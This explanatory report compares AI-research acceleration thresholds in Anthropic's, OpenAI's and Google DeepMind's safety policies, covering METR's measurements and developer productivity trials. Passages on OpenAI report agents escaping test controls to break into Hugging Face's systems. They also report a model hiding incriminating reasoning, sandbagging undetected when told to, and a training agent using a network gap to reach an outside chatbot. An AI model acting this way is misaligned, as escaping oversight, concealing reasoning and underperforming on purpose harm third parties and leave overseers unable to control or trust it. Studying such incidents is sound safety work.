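Anthropic has had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research since October 2024 and has reworded it several times. On 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares started trading, the company declared in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, but the policy in force by November 2026 requires a delay only in circumstances that depend on what rivals are doing.

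### Replacing a junior researcher

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but none for AI research. Version 2.0 added one in October 2024 for models that can significantly advance AI development, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic feared that such models would bring new capabilities faster than it could test and prepare for them. It also thought they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

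In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold in two. A model would cross AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic needed security at its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3). It also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. AI R&D-5 called for at least ASL-4 security, meant to keep out state attackers, but Anthropic had left most of that level undefined.

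Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was sabotage by the AI inside the company, rather than theft of the model.

Anthropic backed these requirements with a general public commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 repeats the promise.

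Anthropic applied these rules to Claude Opus 4.5 and then to Opus 4.6. In a note of 10 February 2026, it announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had given the same warning about Opus 4.5.

A test can rule out a capability only while models fail it. Recent models already beat people on most of the optimisation problems that companies use as tests, but that doesn't show a model could do a junior researcher's whole job. Once models pass, the company has to rely more on subjective evidence, such as the opinions of its own staff.

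Anthropic dealt with this by promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the one for Opus 4.6 with the February note. Anthropic thus did much of what crossing the threshold would have required, without having to settle whether the model had crossed it. That is a sensible way to handle a doubtful case when the required response is a document, but it would be much more burdensome if the response were a pause.

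### The promise Anthropic dropped

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole framework and removed the company's promise to hold back if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

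Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) gives several reasons. Models had come close to thresholds, and the company couldn't tell whether they had passed them. In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can't argue that the risk is low, but those results don't prove that it is high. A proper laboratory trial takes so long that stronger models are available before it ends. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but such ambiguous evidence persuades few people. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth.

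Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the higher security requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable states (SL5 on RAND's scale) as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

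The RAND example is weaker support for dropping the promise at this threshold. For AI that automates research, Anthropic itself recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4, one step below the level that RAND called impossible. The quotation doesn't show that SL4 would be very hard for one company to reach, though it may be.

The main argument for the change applies at every security level. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that this had not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

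Karnofsky, whose primer explained if-then commitments to a wider audience, argued for the change. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. But he objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. In a follow-up post, he calls version 3.0 a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks that if Anthropic won't meet the standards it recommends to everyone else even while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

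The objection about trust holds even if Anthropic is right that stopping while others continue would do harm. The company withdrew the promise before it reached the higher thresholds, which is more honest than breaking it after reaching them. But it did so just before the promise could have become hard to keep, so a rival now has reason to expect that other such promises will last only until they become hard to keep too. The dispute went on through the autumn. In October the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the dropped commitment in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

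Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the clause adds no obligation, but it does prevent anyone inside Anthropic from arguing that the policy rules out a pause it doesn't require.

Anthropic must still delay in two cases, both depending on its competitors. First, if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good.

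Davidson's speed limit also has an exception for competition, but a lab that wants to go faster must prove that the exception applies. Anthropic may go ahead unless it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or well protected. Since companies keep their best models to themselves for months, Anthropic will often lack clear evidence of either kind, and its rule then allows it to go ahead.

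### Doubled progress

In version 3.0, Anthropic also replaced the threshold of automating a junior researcher's work with one based on whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic settled on the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve.

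The choice matters a great deal because staff reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity in the Opus 4.8 period. If Anthropic took those reports at face value, it would probably have crossed a threshold based on productivity well before November. AI R&D-5 already measured progress, through the growth of effective compute, which is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic chose to measure progress to give itself more room. But in its April note, Anthropic called the change a minor update that did not significantly alter the substance, while in the changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

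Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change the AI research threshold. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has the fullest definition. Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

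- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend looks likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

To count as doubled, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

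Anthropic's changelog explains that, under the second baseline, needing AI merely to keep up the old pace would not count as crossing the threshold. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and if other factors keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up, the trend may simply continue. A company could therefore depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing by this route, though it would still cross if its models could replace its whole research staff. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

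Version 3.4 gives an example in which, in a normal year, compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times, which is three years' worth of software progress in one. Under these assumptions, Anthropic's doubling of total progress is the same as the tripling of software progress that Davidson treats as the danger. His warning sign, a doubling of software progress, would multiply effective compute by 3 × 9 = 27 in a year, making total progress only 1.5 times as fast as normal. Anthropic's threshold is therefore higher than the level at which Davidson would have a lab pause, although Anthropic can meet it on the basis of a forecast, which may bring the date forward.

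### What Anthropic has to do at the threshold

Version 3.4 lists what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold regardless of what its rivals do. It will fund ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will examine its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their inner workings. Its own testers should become better at getting round its models' safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people to find such weaknesses. It will publish risk reports on all this, reviewed by at least one independent expert party.

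Some of this work was under way or finished before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed its goal for internal testers on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons safeguards. Starting early is good practice, but it means crossing the threshold changes less. The clearest new obligation is the outside review, which becomes compulsory when a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and redactions prevent the public from judging the company's conclusions.

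Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor malicious employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, allowing for the possibility that AI has manipulated the evidence. These requirements are similar to Davidson's, but Anthropic does not promise to meet them unilaterally.

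### Measuring a doubling

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July. According to Zinner, the company wrote that leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

Whether a company crosses the threshold in 2026 can depend on a judgement about what caused its 2025 speed-up, because the cause can change the baseline. In an invented example, a company progresses at a rate of 1 until 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026. If AI caused the 2025 speed-up, the observed baseline is 1 and the company has more than doubled its pace. If other factors caused it and it lasted long enough to count, the baseline is 1.5 and the multiple is only 1.6.

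METR had access to a private version of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also wrote privately that it had plausibly exceeded a factor of two overall, although it thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. In the public report, Anthropic disclosed only that the figure was below two.

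Anthropic's next published figures were lower than 1.97. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports estimates of at least 1.5 in the September system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, Anthropic's smaller line. Anthropic did not designate Opus 5.5 as crossing the threshold. But by the arithmetic in Anthropic's own worked example, a factor of 1.5 in total progress corresponds to a doubling of software progress.

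METR published a broader study on 5 November, after 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. The company's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true rate could be well below or well above double. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October, to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. On average, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they overestimated by half, that figure would be far above 1.9, which is why the wording of version 3.1 mattered.

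The estimate of about 1.9 includes recent models that Anthropic hasn't released, and Mowshowitz attributes the rise from about 1.7 to their inclusion. An outsider who follows only public releases would therefore tend to see the acceleration late and with fewer data points.

Experts who read METR's study disagreed about whether Anthropic was still below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR judged from the study and the policy that the company seemed to have already crossed it. Greenblatt, whose roadmap uses a threefold threshold, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

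### Met on the strength of a forecast

In its original filing for investors on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

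The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, seems to contradict this. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's whole research staff. But the card is about one model, while the prospectus is about the direction of the company's research. Version 3.4 also allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it only expects.

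Acting on a forecast avoids the delay in Davidson's 18-month measurement, but a forecast is harder for others to check. Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material METR could not publish.

The declaration has not brought a general pause. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Just before the share listing, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to a summary in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed some pretraining, which Amodei counts among its voluntary actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

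### The company as its own judge

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, but their approval is needed only if it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals' risks.

Anthropic eventually ruled that it had met its own threshold, before the published evidence required that conclusion. This counts against the simplest worry, that a company will never admit to crossing a threshold it set itself. But the admission had much milder consequences than it would have had a year earlier. If Anthropic had still needed ASL-4 security before it could continue, it would have had a strong reason to rule that 1.97 fell short of the threshold of two.

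The ruling may even have helped sell shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as resting the core business plan on recursive self-improvement. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improvement to prospective investors as a competitive advantage. But a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be accurate there that it lacks in a voluntary policy. Zinner found no separate announcement of the ruling in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

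METR's access did the most to inform outsiders. Without it, they would not have learned that Anthropic privately thought it might have more than doubled progress by July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up research would spread the risk that the threshold is about, but it is a stronger reason to withhold methods than to withhold a conclusion such as "plausibly above two".

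Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily. Its policy requires outside review only once the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, or if the Trust asks for one sooner. An outside check is most useful just before that point, when the company may be reading a borderline result in its own favour. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements. For example, if it required outside review at an estimated factor of 1.5, reviewers would be involved before the company had to decide whether the factor had reached two.

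## The thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI still promises to halt development when AI speeds up AI research enough, while Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February 2026. But OpenAI would halt only after measuring a fivefold acceleration, whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubling.

### OpenAI's two levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each category has a High level, for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical level, for models that could create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category in this version because a rapid acceleration of AI research would be hard to track and its effects might be irreversible.

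A model reaches the High level in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet its High security standard. It also expects to have made significant progress by then on the much larger safety and security investments that the Critical level would need.

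A model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It works as a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI calls this the leading indicator.
- It causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the faster pace lasts for several months. This is the lagging indicator. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

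At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls sufficient for it. It must then apply them during development, even to a model it never plans to release. OpenAI writes the standard itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model has crossed a level and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

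### The distance between High and Critical

The High level concerns how much work researchers get done, while the lagging indicator at Critical concerns how fast models improve. The square-root formula from the first section allows a rough comparison. If the assistant does as much work as the researcher, research labour doubles, software progress becomes 1.4 times as fast, and total AI progress becomes 1.2 times as fast. A new generation of models usually benefits from more compute as well as better software, so Critical is closest to total progress becoming five times as fast. If compute keeps growing as before, software would have to improve nine times as fast, which takes 81 times the research labour.

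| Threshold | Research labour | Software progress | Total AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Davidson's warning sign | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's doubling | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenAI's Critical, lagging indicator | 81 | 9 | 5 |

The figures depend on the formula, but the gap between OpenAI's two levels is wide under any plausible version of it. Progress could quadruple without triggering any new requirement, unless OpenAI judged that a model was already a superhuman researcher or soon would be. The lower level, High, is less of a problem. An early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called it "not too high" and saw little to fear in this category from models below it.

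The waiting period adds to the delay. If "several months" means six, a lab working at five times the 2024 pace makes 6 × 5 = 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it meets the lagging indicator. If it means three, the lab makes 15 months of progress. Both figures assume that the pace jumps straight to five times the 2024 rate. If it climbs steadily over a year instead, it averages three times the 2024 rate, and the lab makes another 36 months of progress during the climb. With a six-month waiting period, the lab would then halt 18 months after the acceleration began, having made five and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate.

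### Objections and an alternative

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that the threshold comes too late, and estimates that about three years of progress would occur before a halt. The leading indicator hardly helps. It may be met before the measured speed-up, but a model that meets it already does research better than the best people, so the danger is already present.

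OpenAI can answer part of this objection. Its framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so the company doesn't have to wait for months of measurements before acting. But the halt applies only when a model reaches Critical, and the company doesn't have to make a forecast by any particular date.

The post's second complaint is that nobody can measure the threshold. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or give a number for "several months". The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly algorithms for the main training stage become more efficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that such uncertainty might hide a fivefold acceleration. This goes too far, because the ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 3.2, and a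 fivefold change would be easier to detect than a twofold one. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, left open whether progress had doubled but easily ruled out a fivefold speed-up.

The best argument for OpenAI's high multiple is that it makes a company less likely to halt by mistake and leaves it less room to argue that a real crossing was noise. However, the company also gets a clear answer much later. An outside review at a lower multiple would make that delay less of a problem, and would also help at Anthropic.

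The post also objects that OpenAI judges itself. In the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of the three categories without an outside evaluator. Independent testers would help most with the leading indicator, because they could test a model on research tasks without seeing the company's records. They would need the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, to internal models and past results, to check the lagging indicator.

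The post's last complaint is that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The post calls this an escape hatch, but OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI needs good evidence about its rivals before it can relax its requirements.

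The condition about overall risk should also be harder to meet for self-improvement than for weapons. If terrorists can already get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI's model may add little danger. But a company losing control of its AI would add danger even if another company had already lost control of its own. The weakness is that OpenAI makes this judgement too, and "more protective" requires little if the rival has almost no protections.

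As an alternative, the post proposes a halt when METR's estimate of a model's time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. The time horizon is the length of task the model completes half the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher working without AI needs to produce a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. The author admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary and cares more about setting one in advance.

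This threshold would probably trigger a halt earlier, and it does not depend on a company's account of its own progress. But it measures what models can do, not how much they speed up research, so a lab short of compute might have to halt even though its research had barely sped up. Someone would also have to write and time enough two-month tasks to test models on, and decide what counts as a month. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, while two calendar months contain about 1,460. At the post's assumed rate of one doubling every three and a half months, choosing one over the other would move the halt by about seven months.

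### OpenAI's ratings and the promised rewrite

The first models that OpenAI rated under version 2, o3 and o4-mini, fell below High in all three categories. In 2026, the company's most prominent ratings have concerned cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest broadly released model at the time, rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and gives no rating for self-improvement.

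OpenAI's description of its own research sounds close to the High threshold. In September it announced that it had an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. An agent's workday may be worth much less than an engineer's, so the figure doesn't show whether OpenAI has reached High, but a capable assistant for every researcher no longer sounds far off.

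A High rating would change little, because it requires the same security standard as a High rating in cybersecurity, and OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. The rating would mainly serve as a public warning that the acceleration had begun.

The Critical threshold matters far more, and OpenAI may be about to redefine it. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to "evolve" the framework and bring in outside organisations, but it gives no date and does not mention the fivefold threshold.

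The rewrite does not seem to have appeared by late November. Early that month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, and rated it Critical in terms that match the 2025 text, judging by The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, but it is not a new version of the framework. The self-improvement levels therefore appear unchanged, although OpenAI has also proposed another kind of limit, based on how well a model predicts text.

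OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It includes self-improvement among the causes of losing control of AI, but its three tiers for that risk depend on a model's skill, autonomy and ability to evade monitoring, and none mentions a speed-up. The promise to halt at a fivefold pace is in the document OpenAI describes as its own approach, not in the one it designates as its framework under California's law, so the promise may be easier to change.

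### What happened when Astra reached Critical

No company has yet had to halt at OpenAI's self-improvement threshold. But the framework also requires a halt at a Critical rating in cybersecurity, so Astra is a partial test of the promise to halt.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the controls around an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. This accident, rather than a threshold, led OpenAI to stop research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then restored the runs one by one under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

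OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. On 18 August, many of these workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run.

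OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) formally confirmed the Critical rating and said the safeguards were sufficient for release. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI therefore slowed down, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. But it never halted Astra's development entirely, because some training and testing already met the new requirements. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, it worked out the requirements while Astra was in development and judged for itself when they were good enough.

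The evidence for the safeguards is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

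On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in the network controls to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In August OpenAI had told staff to pause work if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

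For the public, OpenAI restricted the dangerous functions instead of withholding the model. Only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced cyber abilities at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. The company acknowledged that this would block some legitimate security work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, went first to selected security partners and trusted defenders, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*

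That solution would not work for self-improvement. OpenAI can keep a hacking tool from criminals while letting defenders use it, but the user who could set off a dangerous acceleration is OpenAI itself. Isolation, monitoring and tests before internal use would still help, but none of them limits the pace of research. Even with better supervision, research could move faster than the company's ability to check what its models are doing. OpenAI would also be more tempted to declare its safeguards sufficient, because halting would mean giving up the speed-up.

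### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of what would reach its first "critical capability level" for machine-learning research. Davidson's danger threshold is also a tripling of that pace.

By version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025, Google DeepMind had one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with past rates, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. The second level is a lower bar than OpenAI's superhuman scientist or Anthropic's test of replacing its whole research staff, because automating one team at a time would be enough.

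Reaching one of these levels triggers a review, not an automatic halt. Before releasing such a model or deploying it widely inside the company, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low. Including internal deployment matters because a model can speed up a company's research without being released to the public. In November 2025, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level, but that finding is now too old to show whether its newest models have.

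## Trials and tests of how much AI speeds up technical work

Most acceleration thresholds concern the rate of AI progress, which outsiders can rarely measure directly. They have instead timed programmers, counted the code programmers produce, and tested what models can do on their own.

### Timing developers with and without AI

In the best-known trial, AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. They did 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

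The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they needed 80 minutes with it but needed 119, so they overestimated their speed by about half. Staff who made the same error would report that AI had doubled their speed when it had raised it by about a third.

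Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted time savings of almost 40%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that the result might not hold elsewhere, because these developers knew their code very well and their projects had high standards.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup.

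Developers have to do half their tasks without AI, and the more it helps them, the less willing they are to give it up. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. A participant in the first trial also describes holding back important or daunting tasks in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*.

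A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight others that take 2 hours each without AI and 10% less with it. If the developer submits only those eight, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of about two-thirds.

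*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. METR's data show an overall speed-up of about 6%, and assumptions that deliberately favour AI raise it to 20%. The accuracy of the correction depends on guesses about work that nobody timed.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks for everyone, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last design would stop people from holding back particular tasks but make recruiting even harder. The trials Davidson proposed, in which only some staff have the newest model, would avoid part of the problem. But to estimate the total gain over working without AI, a company would have to multiply the gains from each successive model. If four successive models each make staff 20% faster, the total gain is 2.1-fold.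 But if each estimate could be wrong by 10 percentage points in the same direction, the total could be from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold.

The same difficulty affects thresholds that compare a company's progress with what it would have been without AI, such as one of the two in Anthropic's policy. The longer all of a company's staff work with AI, the less the company knows about how fast it would progress without it.

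Surveys are easier to run than trials. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The two can differ a lot because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on how the question was worded.

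Even the answers about value may be too high. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent claimed a 1.3-fold gain, although Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown in a different group at about that time. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers rather than only the people doing the work.

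### Counting code

Researchers with access to company records can compare each person's output before and after that person started using AI, so nobody has to give it up for the study. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, did this at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review and the company then adds to its code. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

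The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The extra work seems real, since the typical pull request became larger and most of the gain did not come from longer hours. But AI may not have caused all of the increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. This comparison gave their main estimate, a 1.46-fold increase.

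Two other standard methods gave averages of only 1.14 and 1.18 for the whole period after developers adopted AI, and neither clearly ruled out the possibility that AI had no effect. He and colleagues think these methods understate AI's effect because they attribute a steep rise in early 2026 to other changes across the company. Even an outsider with excellent records could therefore disagree with the company about whether AI had doubled its output.

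Linking the gain to a particular model was harder still. When He and colleagues added a fake model release to their analysis, in a month with no real one, the fake release seemed to raise output as much as the real ones did.

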